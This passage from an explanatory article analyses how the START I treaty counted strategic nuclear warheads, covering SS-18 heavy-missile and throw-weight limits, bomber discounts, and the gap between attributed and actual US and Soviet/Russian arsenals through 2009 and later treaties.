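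American planners also valued the empty warhead positions. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) lists a secure "hedge and reconstitution (upload) capacity" among the goals in studies by the command responsible for US nuclear forces. Bush had objected to the same capacity on the Soviet side in his letter of June 1991. A Trident II that carried four reentry vehicles but counted as eight preserved this capacity legally, because the Navy could add four more without changing the missile's treaty count.

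## The separate limits on heavy missiles and total throw-weight

The SS-18 and the SS-24 both counted as ten warheads, but the SS-18 was a much larger missile. Norris and Cochran put its throw-weight at 16,700 pounds, about 7.6 metric tons, and the SS-24's at 5,000 pounds, about 2.3 tons. Their figures are rough, and some seem low. For example, they give the SS-19 about 3.6 tons, while the treaty database lists 4.35. By their estimates, the 308 SS-18s could lift about 2,330 tons, nearly as much as all the American long-range missiles together. START I set a separate limit on heavy missiles and also capped the total throw-weight of each side's missiles.

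### Why the United States singled out the SS-18

American officials feared a surprise attack on their ICBM silos. Each SS-18 carried ten accurate warheads of 550 to 750 kilotons each, by Norris and Cochran's estimate. The September 1990 data in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1998) imply that the United States had 1,000 ICBMs in silos. War planners normally aim two warheads at a hardened target to be sure of destroying it. At that rate one SS-18 could threaten five silos, and 200 of the 308 SS-18s could threaten all 1,000.

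*The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and its verification*, a report from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the cut in SS-18s as part of an effort to reduce the weapons that pose the greatest first-strike threat.

The SS-18's spare throw-weight was another worry. If the Soviet Union had developed a 200-kilogram reentry vehicle and used 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight for reentry vehicles, the share START I assumed for most new missiles, each SS-18 could have carried 15 instead of ten. A force of 308 SS-18s could then have carried 1,540 more than the treaty count showed. This would have taken time, because the missile would have needed a new platform to hold 15 reentry vehicles. START I also banned flight tests with more than ten, so the Soviet Union would have had to break the treaty to test the design or rely on it without flight tests.

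### The rules for heavy missiles

SALT II defined a heavy ICBM as any ICBM with a greater launch weight or throw-weight than the heaviest "light" ICBM either side had deployed at signature, according to the text The American Presidency Project published as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. START I instead used fixed thresholds of 106,000 kilograms for launch weight and 4,350 kilograms for throw-weight. These figures come from the database entry for the SS-19, according to the US commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, so the SS-19 stayed just outside the heavy class. If any one missile of a type exceeded either threshold, the whole type was classified as heavy.

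Besides halving the SS-18 force to 154 missiles and 1,540 attributed warheads, the treaty had several rules to stop it from growing in other ways. Under Article V, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, neither side could:

- produce, flight-test or deploy a new type of heavy ICBM, or any heavy SLBM;
- increase the launch weight or throw-weight of an existing heavy ICBM;
- put heavy ICBMs on mobile launchers;
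- convert other launchers to hold them, or build additional silos for them, except as replacements;
- reduce the number of warheads attributed to them.

The last rule, in paragraph 2(g), confirms that neither side could download heavy missiles for credit. Without it, the Soviet Union could have used its remaining downloading allowance to remove 354 warheads from SS-18s, put 354 on other missiles, and still had the lifting capacity to reload the SS-18s later.

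Because the attributed number could not change, the limit of 1,540 warheads added nothing to the limit of 154 missiles. Marshal Akhromeyev said in December 1987 that the Soviet side had agreed to express the limit in warheads as well, to address American concerns, according to the record published by the Office of the Historian.

A side could build a replacement silo only after an accident or in "other extraordinary circumstances". In December 1990 the Soviet foreign and defence ministers explained that these circumstances might include political developments inside the country. Later that month Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, assured the Americans that the exception covered only silos lost in accidents or threatened by internal political emergencies, and would not permit extensive new construction. Kazakhstan, where some of the SS-18s were based, became independent a year later.

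The treaty set interim ceilings for missile warheads as a whole but none for heavy missiles. The Soviet Union could have met the early deadlines by scrapping older missiles and left the SS-18s until last. To prevent this, the heads of the two delegations exchanged letters on 30 July 1991, the day before the signing. The Soviet Union promised to eliminate at least 22 SS-18 launchers a year until 154 remained, which would complete the required cut of 154 launchers within seven years. It could have no more than 242 after three years and 198 after five. The wording left some doubt about whether the promise was legally binding, so Foreign Minister Bessmertnykh confirmed in another letter on 31 July that it was.

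The Soviet Union had to destroy these silos and could not convert them for smaller missiles, but it could have kept the SS-18s it removed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, START I required either side to destroy ballistic missiles only under its limit on spare mobile ICBMs. Using the SS-18s again would have been difficult, because a silo base could hold at most four spare missiles of each type and the treaty banned reloading a silo in less than 12 hours.

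In April 1990 the United States wanted to ban the production, testing and modernization of all heavy ICBMs, including existing ones, while the Soviet Union would accept a ban only on new types. The treaty largely follows the Soviet position, apart from the freeze on weight and throw-weight, so the Soviet Union could replace old SS-18s with more accurate ones. Because a warhead's chance of destroying a silo depends on its accuracy and yield, half as many missiles could pose more than half the original threat.

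### A ceiling on total throw-weight

The rules for heavy missiles did not restrict missiles just below the threshold. Suppose the Soviet Union kept its 154 SS-18s and built 800 new ICBMs, each with a throw-weight of 4,350 kilograms and four 400-kilogram reentry vehicles. None of the new missiles would be heavy, and each would count as four warheads. With the SS-18s, the total would be 4,740, within the limit of 4,900 missile warheads. But the new missiles alone would have a total throw-weight of 3,480 tons, leaving room for only about 15 SS-18s under START I's ceiling of 3,600 tons.

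The Congressional Research Service (1982) described an early Reagan administration plan that would first cut each side to about 5,000 missile warheads on no more than 850 missiles, and equalize the two sides' throw-weight only in a second phase.

By the Washington summit of December 1987, the Soviet side had agreed to cut its throw-weight by about half. Akhromeyev wanted to record this in a unilateral Soviet statement. Lehman wanted the treaty to make the level remaining after the Soviet cut a ceiling for both countries. Akhromeyev asked whether one side could then have more throw-weight than the other. Nitze said that either side could be below the ceiling, and Akhromeyev accepted this. Under the draft text that followed, which the Office of the Historian has also published, neither side would exceed the reduced Soviet level.

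According to Norris and Cochran's summary of the talks in April 1990, the two sides had not agreed on a starting point for the throw-weight cut. The United States measured it from the end of 1986, and the Soviet Union from the signing of the treaty. The final ceiling of 3,600 tons was 54 percent of the 6,626 tons the Soviet Union had in September 1990, or nearly 290 tons more than half. The United States, at 2,361 tons, could legally have increased its throw-weight by 52 percent.

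The cap probably forced few cuts beyond those the warhead limits already required. Norris and Cochran's figures give their projected 1998 Soviet force a throw-weight of about 2,530 tons, but their 1990 total was about a sixth lower than the official one. Correcting for that raises the projection to about 3,030 tons, still well under the ceiling. The cap mattered more because it ruled out a different force, such as the 800 large missiles in the example above.

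### How the sides measured throw-weight

Each missile type had an agreed throw-weight, just as it had an agreed number of warheads. The database listed the values for existing types, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. The total for a side was:

total throw-weight = sum, over all types, of (deployed missiles of that type × accountable throw-weight)

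The US State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* sets each missile type's accountable throw-weight at the greatest throw-weight demonstrated in a flight test of that type. For most missiles, throw-weight was the weight of the final rocket stage's payload, including reentry vehicles, decoys and test instruments. The Soviets insisted on leaving out the shroud because it only protects the payload as the missile climbs through the atmosphere.

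A side might have tried to hide some of a missile's payload by releasing it just before the final engine shut down. The released weight could still fly far enough to show how the missile performed with a heavier load. To prevent this, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol*, the negotiators counted anything that separated once the final stage was within 1,000 metres per second of its speed at engine shutdown, or at the first release of a reentry vehicle or decoy if that came earlier.

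The SS-N-23 caused a dispute because the Americans understood that its final stage released the reentry vehicles directly, without a separate platform. For missiles of this kind, the protocol adds the weight of the stage and its remaining fuel to the throw-weight. The Americans believed the negotiators had written this rule with only the SS-N-23 in mind. Late in the talks, the Soviet side announced that none of its missiles, including the SS-N-23, were of this kind. The United States let the lower throw-weight figure stand but reserved the right to challenge such a figure for any new or modified missile of similar design.

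An owner could test a new missile with a light load to get a low throw-weight value, a problem like the one behind the 40 percent rule. The protocol therefore set a minimum value equal to the greatest load the missile could carry 11,000 kilometres if it was an ICBM, or 9,500 kilometres if it was an SLBM. The owner calculated this minimum using standard assumptions, such as full fuel tanks and a spherical, non-rotating Earth.

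The Soviet side had the opposite worry, that a missile might be counted as having more throw-weight than it could lift in service. Soviet engineers put extra instruments on early test missiles and flew them over shorter distances. The protocol ignored the first seven flights unless one of them exceeded the later results by more than 20 percent or 250 kilograms, whichever was less.

The accountable throw-weight of an existing missile type could grow by at most 21 percent. Neither side could raise the number of warheads attributed to an existing missile, so any extra throw-weight would have made room for uncounted warheads. The SS-19 apparently could not use this allowance, because its throw-weight was already 4,350 kilograms and any increase would have made it a heavy missile.

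Each side used its own remote monitoring systems to check the other's figures. To help with this, the owner of a new missile had to announce two of its test flights in advance, at least 30 days apart. If the sides disagreed about a new or increased value, the owner's figure applied until the joint commission settled it.

### Did the limits protect American silos?

Norris and Cochran thought halving the SS-18s would do little to protect American silos. In 1990 there were about three SS-18 warheads for every silo. They expected the United States to have slightly fewer silos after START I, and concluded that the ratio "does not improve very much". But if the number of warheads fell by half and the number of silos fell only slightly, the ratio would fall by almost half.

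Their projection has between 600 and 850 American ICBMs in silos, depending on how many Peacekeepers and new small ICBMs became mobile. Mehuron's chart lists 50 Peacekeepers and 500 Minuteman IIIs, for a lower total of 550. The table shows the consequences of each figure, including how many SS-18 warheads would remain after an attack that used two against every silo.

| American force | Silos | SS-18 warheads | Warheads per silo | Left after two per silo |
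|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | 1,000 | 3,080 | 3.1 | 1,080 |
| Norris and Cochran, most silos | 850 | 1,540 | 1.8 | 160 short |
| Norris and Cochran, fewest silos | 600 | 1,540 | 2.6 | 340 |
| Mehuron's chart | 550 | 1,540 | 2.8 | 440 |

Norris and Cochran's claim does not fit their own projection very well, but it is nearly right for the force in Mehuron's chart. Even 110 SS-18s could threaten all 550 silos.

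Each Soviet warhead used against American silos would also have destroyed about as many warheads as before. In 1990 the Soviet Union would have used 2,000 warheads to attack silos holding 2,450, destroying about 1.2 American warheads for each one used. In Mehuron's chart, it would use 1,100 to attack silos holding 1,400 after downloading, destroying about 1.3 for each one used. These ratios are upper limits because they assume that every silo attacked is destroyed. The Soviet Union would have had fewer SS-18 warheads left after the attack, though, and the United States fewer warheads at risk in silos.

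### A full ban on heavy missiles

In September 1991, Robert Reischauer, director of the Congressional Budget Office, described to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a stricter option that would keep START I's overall warhead level but ban heavy missiles (Reischauer 1991). Its purpose was to reduce the risk that the Soviet Union would leave a treaty and quickly add warheads to its large missiles.

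A ban on heavy missiles would address this risk more directly than halving the force, because the 154 remaining SS-18s could still have taken on 770 extra warheads with the hypothetical 200-kilogram reentry vehicles. Even under a ban, other missiles would still have spare capacity.

Reischauer thought the Soviet Union would be unlikely to accept an agreement that limited only its own forces. The option therefore combined the ban on heavy missiles with a ban on a large American defence system against up to 1,500 warheads, while allowing a smaller one against attacks of about 200 or fewer. It would have saved the United States about $2.3 billion a year, nearly all of it from not building the larger defence system, because the United States had no heavy missiles to retire. START II, signed in 1993, went further and banned all land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

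### Equal limits with unequal effects

During the December 1987 talks, Akhromeyev had raised the objection Reischauer anticipated. The United States wanted a ceiling of 3,300 warheads on ICBMs but none on submarine missiles. Akhromeyev said the Soviet Union did not plan to exceed 3,300, but asked why it should accept such a limit if the United States would not accept one on submarine missiles. He argued that the ceiling might be legally equal but would in practice be a Soviet concession, because the two countries had built different forces.

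Nitze answered that the ceiling would bind the United States too, and Lehman said it should cause no difficulty if the Soviet Union did not intend to exceed it. Neither reply really answers the objection, because by Norris and Cochran's count the United States had 2,450 warheads attributed to ICBMs in 1990, well below the 3,300 ceiling, while the Soviet Union had 6,450. By April 1990 the Soviet side was asking for a ceiling of 3,300 on submarine warheads if there was to be one on ICBMs. That would have allowed only 17 fully loaded Trident II submarines, one fewer than in the force Mehuron charts. The final treaty has neither ceiling.

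The same objection applies to the heavy-missile limit and the throw-weight cap, both of which forced cuts only on the Soviet side. Akhromeyev complained that there could be "no one way traffic" in concessions, and cited throw-weight and the bomber rule as concessions the Soviets had made. The American case is stronger for heavy missiles than for ICBMs in general, because the SS-18 had the most warheads and lifting capacity for an attack on silos. The ban on new heavy types also prevented the United States from building one.

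The limit of 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs also applied equally to two very different forces. The United States had deployed no mobile ICBMs. The Soviet Union had 170 SS-25s and 58 SS-24s. Some of the SS-24s were in silos, so it had at most 750 warheads on mobile missiles. The limit restricted future deployments but required no cuts from either side, which is why the treaty has no interim ceilings for mobile missiles.

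Norris and Cochran projected 400 SS-25s and 75 SS-24s for 1998. If all of them were mobile, they would count as 1,150 warheads, so the Soviet Union would have had to put at least five SS-24s in silos. The United States had considered putting its 50 Peacekeepers on railcars and building 500 small single-warhead ICBMs. Even if all these missiles were mobile, they would count as only 1,000 warheads.

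A mobile missile is hard to find, so its owner has less reason to fear losing it in a surprise attack. The argument for limiting SS-18s would therefore favour allowing more mobile missiles. Norris and Cochran called the American position "schizophrenic", because the United States wanted its own missiles to be safe from attack while keeping Soviet missiles vulnerable. The difficulty of counting mobile missiles was a better reason for limiting them. The treaty also limited each side to 250 spare missiles of the mobile types and 110 spare mobile launchers, to make hidden reserves harder to build up.

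## How far real arsenals differed from the treaty count

Under START I's rules, the bomber discount made the warhead count too low, while empty launchers and lightly loaded missiles made it too high. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty, the discount mattered more, and by most estimates each had more actual warheads than attributed ones. By the time the treaty expired, the United States had nearly three attributed warheads for every warhead it deployed.

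The attributed totals are exact because they come from the treaty's database. The actual totals for the early years are analysts' estimates, most of them made by multiplying the number of missiles or bombers by an assumed load. Official American figures are also available for the last years.

### At signature

On 1 September 1990 the United States had 10,563 attributed warheads and the Soviet Union 10,271, so reaching 6,000 meant cuts of 43 and 42 percent. Norris and Cochran estimated the actual numbers a few months earlier at 11,974 and 11,320. The table compares their estimates with the database figures from the Arms Control Association.

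| | Attributed, September 1990 | Actual (estimate), mid-1990 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US missiles | 8,210 | 7,474 | −736 |
| US bombers | 2,353 | 4,500 | +2,147 |
| **US total** | 10,563 | 11,974 | +1,411 |
| Soviet missiles | 9,416 | 10,092 | +676 |
| Soviet bombers | 855 | 1,228 | +373 |
| **Soviet total** | 10,271 | 11,320 | +1,049 |

American bombers had nearly twice as many weapons as the treaty attributed to them. Norris and Cochran's estimate of 4,500 consists of 1,600 cruise missiles, 1,100 short-range missiles and 1,800 bombs. They called the number of bombs difficult to gauge, so it is probably the least reliable part of their total.

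For American missiles, the treaty count was the higher of the two, because it included four submarines that Norris and Cochran did not list.

The apparent surplus of Soviet missile warheads comes mostly from Norris and Cochran's assumption that every SS-N-18 carried seven warheads, which gives 640 more in all than Gorbachev's later figures imply. Subtracting these 640 lowers the Soviet total to 10,680 and its gap with the treaty count to 409, nearly all of it from bombers. Adding the extra reentry vehicles on the SS-11 and SS-N-6, which Norris and Cochran left out of their total, would raise both numbers by 612.

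Reischauer of the Congressional Budget Office gave a higher American total of 12,850 for early 1991. His office assumed a full load for every bomber: 24 weapons on a B-1, 20 on a B-52H and 12 on a B-52G. That comes to 5,152 bomber weapons, about 650 more than Norris and Cochran's figure. The 5,152 is the number the aircraft could carry, which may be more than the Air Force had for them.

The database also included many bombers that neither estimate included. Its figures imply 479 B-52s, while Norris and Cochran listed 173. Of the 479, 189 counted as cruise-missile bombers, with 150 counted at ten warheads each and the 39 above that threshold at twelve each. The other 290 counted as one warhead each. Most of the B-52s missing from Norris and Cochran's list were presumably retired aircraft, which stayed in the count until the United States destroyed them by the treaty's procedures.

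### What analysts expected the treaty to leave

Norris and Cochran projected both arsenals for 1998, after the reductions. In September 1991, once the treaty's terms were final, Reischauer did the same for the United States. The table has one column for both attributed and actual missile warheads because in both projections every missile carries exactly the number of warheads attributed to it.

| Projection | Missile warheads, attributed and actual | Bomber weapons, attributed | Bomber weapons, actual | Total attributed | Total actual |
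|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Norris and Cochran) | 4,824 | 1,083 | 4,098 | 5,907 | 8,922 |
| United States (Reischauer) | 4,877 | 1,122 | 5,578 | 5,999 | 10,455 |
| Soviet Union (Norris and Cochran) | 4,898 | 1,085 | 1,990 | 5,983 | 6,888 |

Bombers therefore account for the whole difference between the attributed and actual totals. That difference is 3,015 or 4,456 weapons for the United States, depending on the projection, and 905 for the Soviet Union. The final treaty allowed up to 16 cruise missiles on every Soviet bomber, more than Norris and Cochran assumed for the Bear H. With full loads, the same force would have had about 1,200 uncounted weapons.

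The two American projections are 1,533 weapons apart, for three reasons:

- **B-1 loads.** Both projections have 97 B-1s. Reischauer's office gave each one 24 weapons and Norris and Cochran gave it 16, which makes a difference of 778 after rounding.
- **The number of B-2s.** Reischauer's office used the administration's plan for 75. Norris and Cochran assumed 36, because Congress had authorized only 16 by then and they expected money to be short. At 18 weapons each, the extra 39 aircraft add 702.
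- **Missiles.** Reischauer's force has 53 more missile warheads.

The assumption about the B-1's load thus mattered slightly more than the number of B-2s. Both projections of the B-2 fleet were too high. Using the 21 that the Air Force ended up with would lower Norris and Cochran's actual total by 270 but their attributed total by only 15. Reischauer's totals would fall by 972 and 54, respectively.

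### Were these "50 percent reductions"?

The idea of halving the arsenals predates the START negotiations. The American diplomat George Kennan proposed an immediate 50 percent cut in all types of nuclear weapons in May 1981. A year later Reagan called for a smaller cut, one-third of missile warheads. In November 1985 he and Gorbachev adopted "50 percent reductions in nuclear arms" as a principle at their first summit, in Geneva. According to Norris and Cochran, the Reagan and Bush administrations and much of the press then described START as a 50 percent reduction.

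The percentage depends on what one measures:

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ICBMs | None to cut | 50% |
| Attributed missile warheads | 40% | 48% |
| Attributed warheads, total | 43% | 42% |
| Delivery vehicles, official data | 29% | 36% |
| Delivery vehicles, Norris and Cochran | 15% | 35% |
| Actual warheads, Norris and Cochran | 25% | 35% |
| Actual warheads, from Reischauer's figures | 19% | No estimate |

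The official percentages come from the US commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. For actual Soviet warheads, Norris and Cochran give a reduction of about 35 percent, but their totals, 11,320 before and 6,888 after, work out to 39 percent. Counting the SS-N-18s at their real load in the starting total brings the reduction to 35 percent.

The claim was true of heavy missiles and nearly true of Soviet missile warheads. It was rounded up generously for all attributed warheads, and it was wrong by a factor of two or more for actual American warheads. By Norris and Cochran's figures, the two countries' combined total of actual warheads would have fallen from about 23,300 to 16,000, a little under a third.

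Much of that cut would have reversed growth that occurred during the negotiations. From 1981 to 1989 the Soviet Union added 3,400 strategic warheads and the United States 2,100. Norris and Cochran calculated that the treaty would take the United States back to roughly its 1973 level and the Soviet Union to its 1980 level.

They also argued that most of the weapons to be retired were old and would have left service anyway. The Minuteman IIs would reach the end of an assumed 30-year life by 1998, and the Navy already planned to retire its Poseidon submarines between 1994 and 1999. Reischauer's figures support this argument. The administration's existing plan would have cut actual strategic warheads from 12,850 to 11,534 without the treaty, and START would remove only about 1,000 more.

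Reischauer qualified this argument by noting that the administration may have trimmed its plan because it expected a treaty. As recently as January 1990, it wanted 132 B-2s and at least 23 Trident submarines, and planned to keep more Minuteman IIs. START looks more demanding when compared with that earlier plan, although tight budgets probably explain some of the change too.

### The count in 1998 and 2001

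By July 1998 the American count had fallen to 7,982 warheads and the Russian count to 6,674. The treaty count also included 866 warheads for Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet missiles and bombers at independence. The last nuclear warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996, according to Woolf, but its remaining 9 SS-19s, 46 SS-24s and 44 bombers counted at their full attributed numbers until Ukraine destroyed them or their launchers.

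The American figures for 1998 probably include many empty launchers too. They imply 650 Minuteman IIIs, up from 500 in 1990, although the United States had finished deploying them in 1975. Most likely, the Air Force had moved missiles to other silos and had not yet destroyed the old silos. By July 2001 the count had fallen to 526 missiles and 1,578 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

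Cruise-missile B-52s accounted for 1,596 warheads in 1998, which fits 150 aircraft counted at ten warheads each and eight at twelve. Norris and Cochran had expected only 95 of these bombers to stay in service after the reductions. Many of the other 63 were probably waiting for demolition.

The Bureau of Arms Control's *START I Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2001) gives the attributed warhead totals for the end of July 2001, four months before the final deadline. Russia was already under the limit with 5,858. The United States had 7,013 and still needed to cut at least 1,013. Ukraine still had 130, on 13 delivery vehicles.

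The number of warheads the United States actually deployed was falling faster than the treaty count. In May 2002, the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, which required each to reduce to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012. Hans Kristensen (2010), a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in *United States Moves Rapidly Toward New START Warhead Limit* that the United States had since removed about 3,436 warheads and still had 1,968 deployed at the end of 2009. Adding the two gives a rough estimate of 5,400 for 2002.

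Once START I's final limit took effect, the attributed total could not legally exceed 6,000 warheads, so the attributed and actual totals must have been fairly close. The United States never deployed the 3,000 to 4,500 uncounted weapons that analysts had projected, largely because the Air Force bought few B-2s and gave its B-1s conventional missions.

### How the American count came to exceed the real load

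The fullest comparison is for January 2009, in the treaty's last year. The U.S. Department of State's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009) breaks down the American treaty count of 5,576 warheads by weapon type. Norris and Kristensen (2009), in *Nuclear Notebook*, a regular survey of nuclear forces in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, estimated the actual number at 2,202.

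| | Attributed | Actual (estimate) | Overcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,250 | 550 | 700 |
| SLBMs | 3,264 | 1,152 | 2,112 |
| Bombers | 1,062 | 500 | 562 |
| **Total** | 5,576 | 2,202 | 3,374 |

The actual total is much more certain than the estimates from 1990. Kristensen (2009) explains in *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early* that the total came from the US government, which did not classify the number of deployed strategic warheads. The analysts made their own breakdown by missiles, submarines and bombers.

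Submarines produced most of the overcount, and the figures for them divide neatly:

1. The treaty attributed 576 warheads to 96 Trident I tubes. These were the tubes of four submarines that the Navy had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles. They held no ballistic missiles, so all 576 warheads were fictitious.
2. The other 14 submarines had 336 tubes for Trident II. Two of these submarines were in overhaul at any time, without missiles ready to fire. Their 48 tubes counted as 384 warheads.
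3. The remaining 12 submarines carried 288 missiles. At eight warheads each, these counted as 2,304. The Navy had reduced the average load to four, so they carried 1,152, exactly half.

Together the three steps account for the whole difference: 576 + 384 + 1,152 = 2,112.

The treaty count included 550 land-based Minuteman III missiles, but the Air Force operated only 450. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that the other 100 were empty silos, which the treaty still counted because nobody had destroyed them. Fifty had belonged to a Minuteman squadron that the Air Force deactivated in 2008, and the other 50 had held Peacekeepers.

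The 450 real missiles carried about 550 warheads, little more than one each. The treaty count was 1,250, which was below three per missile because the United States had by then claimed some credit for downloading. That total fits 350 missiles counted at three warheads and 200 at one. If so, the 100 empty silos accounted for 100 to 300 of the extra warheads, depending on how many of them counted at one. The rest came from real missiles that carried fewer warheads than the treaty counted.

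The database also shows that the United States received credit for downloading submarine missiles. Its 96 Trident I missiles counted as 576 warheads, so the count for each had dropped from eight to six. Woolf names Trident II as the submarine missile downloaded for credit, but the 336 Trident IIs still counted as 2,688 warheads, eight each.

Bombers had once caused the undercount, but by 2009 the treaty overcounted their warheads too. It counted 94 B-52s at ten warheads each, or 940. Norris and Kristensen estimated that the Air Force assigned 350 cruise missiles to about 44 of them, so the count was 590 too high. Another 47 B-52s and 56 B-1s counted as one warhead each but had no nuclear weapons, which added 103 to the overcount. The 47 B-52s were probably retired, since the Air Force's whole B-52 fleet numbered 93 after a crash in 2008.

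The B-2 was the one bomber still undercounted. Nineteen aircraft counted as 19 warheads but had an estimated 150 bombs, so the old discount left 131 weapons out of the count. The net overcount for bombers is 590 + 103 − 131 = 562 warheads.

At the last data exchange, in July 2009, the American count had risen to 5,916, although the United States had not added any weapons. In January it had listed the 50 empty Peacekeeper silos as Minuteman III silos, and in July it listed them under Peacekeeper again, at ten warheads each. If the silos had counted at three warheads each in January, the change would have added 350. The count also lost ten bombers. At one warhead each, that leaves a rise of 340, which matches the published totals.

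Meanwhile the actual number kept falling. In *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate* (2009), Kristensen quotes an official figure of 2,126 for May 2009, down from 2,203 on 5 February. On 31 December, less than four weeks after the treaty expired, the number was 1,968.

The count of delivery vehicles was inflated as well. It stood at 1,188 in July 2009, while the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that 798 were operational in nuclear roles. The other 390 were the 100 empty silos, 144 tubes on submarines that were converted or in overhaul, and 146 bombers without a nuclear mission.

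### Was the overcount a measure of upload potential?

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, START I's counting method was intended to reflect upload potential. On that view, an overcount of more than 3,000 warheads is useful information about what the United States could deploy in a crisis.

This is partly right. The 12 loaded submarines could have taken another 1,152 warheads without exceeding eight per missile, and the two in overhaul would eventually have returned to service. The United States also had the warheads to fill the empty places. Norris and Kristensen estimated that it held about 2,500 in reserve.

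The four converted submarines now had conventional weapons in their tubes, so their 576 attributed warheads were not a good measure of what the Navy could have loaded quickly. The 47 retired B-52s were not much of a reserve either. The count understated the potential of Trident II, which had room for 12 warheads but counted as carrying eight. The 288 missiles on operational submarines could in principle have taken 1,152 more warheads than the treaty counted. An analyst would have had to work out the upload potential type by type, because the treaty total mixed real spare capacity with disused equipment.

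The number of deployed warheads also depended on how "deployed" was defined. The United States counted a warhead as "operationally deployed" if it was on a ballistic missile or at a bomber base. This definition excluded hundreds of warheads in storage at the Navy's two missile submarine bases and the Air Force's three ICBM bases. It excluded about 150 spares and some 288 warheads for submarines in overhaul. The United States could therefore lower the number by moving bombs from a bomber base to a storage site. Still, 2,202 is much closer than 5,576 to the number of weapons ready for use.

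### The Russian gap in 2009

In July 2009, Russia had 3,897 attributed warheads on 809 delivery vehicles. It did not accept the American definition of deployed warheads and published no actual total. Kristensen estimated in early 2009 that Russia had about 2,700 operational strategic warheads, and the Union of Concerned Scientists used a figure of 2,504 for 2010. The overcount was therefore roughly 1,200 to 1,400, less than half the American overcount.

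The State Department's January figures included 216 warheads on 36 tubes for the RSM-56, a new submarine missile that Russia was still flight-testing, and 400 warheads on 40 tubes for the SS-N-20. Both sets of tubes were probably empty, which could explain about half the gap between counted and actual warheads.

START I counted each of Russia's 77 bombers, all with cruise missiles, as eight warheads. Estimates differ partly because that count may have been too high or too low, depending on how many missiles Russia actually had for the bombers.

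Applying the same counting rules to both countries gave a misleading comparison at the end of the treaty. The attributed totals put the United States about 2,000 warheads ahead of Russia, but by these estimates Russia had a few hundred more actual strategic warheads.

### What never entered the count

Stored warheads were the largest omission from the treaty count in 2009. Norris and Kristensen estimated that the American stockpile contained about 5,200 warheads: 2,200 deployed strategic ones, 500 for shorter-range use and 2,500 in reserve. Another 4,200 had left the stockpile and were waiting for dismantlement, for a total of about 9,400. Because START I required neither side to destroy warheads, much of the reduction in deployed forces consisted of moving them into storage.

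The stockpile of 5,200 was close to the treaty count of 5,576 largely by coincidence. Journalists easily confused such totals. Kristensen complained that an Associated Press report had given the whole American stockpile as about 2,300, roughly the number of deployed strategic warheads, and that media around the world were repeating the figure.

He also showed how much the next round of cuts depended on which warheads were counted. According to reports, the Obama administration might cut the "stockpile" by 80 percent, to about 1,000. An 80 percent cut in the actual stockpile would leave about 1,000 warheads, of which perhaps 520 would be deployed. Cutting deployed warheads from the Moscow Treaty's limit of 2,200 to 1,000 would be a reduction of only about 54 percent.

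Spare missiles did not count toward the 6,000 either. The treaty restricted where each side could keep them but, except for mobile ICBMs, not how many it could have. Spare missiles mattered less than stored warheads, because a missile is useless without a launcher, and launchers did count. The treaty also set no limits on spare cruise missiles or other stored bomber weapons.

Long-range nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, like the weapons of the Soviet Backfire bomber, did not count toward the 6,000-warhead limit. A separate declaration covered them, which was politically but not legally binding. According to Norris and Cochran's April 1990 summary of the terms, each side would announce the largest number it planned to deploy, first for the next five years and then for one further year at a time. The Soviet Union wanted the declarations to cover conventional missiles as well.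 Reischauer's testimony lists about 600 American sea-launched cruise missiles in 1991. By 2009 about 100 were still active, all stored on land.

Shorter-range weapons were the biggest omission from the treaty count when the two countries signed START. Reischauer put the American total for these weapons at about 10,000 warheads, including 2,000 artillery shells, 3,500 bombs for Air Force and carrier aircraft, and 1,800 anti-submarine bombs. His office also expected the United States to have 10,455 actual strategic warheads under the treaty. The 5,999 attributed warheads in its projection would therefore have been less than 30 percent of an arsenal of more than 20,000.

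Soviet negotiators had wanted the treaty to count American aircraft in Europe and on carriers as strategic, because they could reach Soviet territory. The United States refused, and the treaty placed no limits on them. In 2009 the United States still had an estimated 200 nuclear bombs at six bases in five European countries.

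## What later treaties counted instead

After START I, the two countries signed START II in 1993 and the Moscow Treaty in 2002, both of which counted warheads differently. New START replaced START I in 2011. The rules varied so much that the same force could count as 1,200 warheads under one treaty and 420 under another.

Suppose the United States has 100 Trident II missiles with four reentry vehicles each, and 20 B-52s equipped for 20 cruise missiles each. It keeps 100 cruise missiles at the bombers' base and has not claimed credit for downloading the Tridents. The table shows how this force would count.

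| Treaty | Warhead limit | Missiles count as | Bombers count as | Example force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 6,000 | Agreed number for the type | Discounted number | 800 + 200 = 1,000 |
| START II (never in force) | 3,000 to 3,500 | Agreed number for the type | Weapons they are equipped for | 800 + 400 = 1,200 |
| Moscow Treaty, by the US method | 1,700 to 2,200 | Warheads on them | Weapons at their bases | 400 + 100 = 500 |
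| New START | 1,550 | Reentry vehicles on them | One each | 400 + 20 = 420 |

### START II

START II kept attributed numbers for missiles but removed the discount for bombers. Each bomber would have counted as the number of nuclear weapons it was equipped to carry. A fleet of 21 B-2s, each equipped for 16 bombs, would have counted as 336 warheads instead of 21 under START I.

Inspectors would have checked the equipment by looking inside the aircraft. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-10*, Russian inspectors could have examined the weapons bays of a B-2, an inspection START I did not allow, although the United States could have covered sensitive parts. This supports Norris and Cochran's view that verification was not the main obstacle to a higher count. The inspectors would have learned how many weapons a bomber could hold, but not how many the Air Force had for it.

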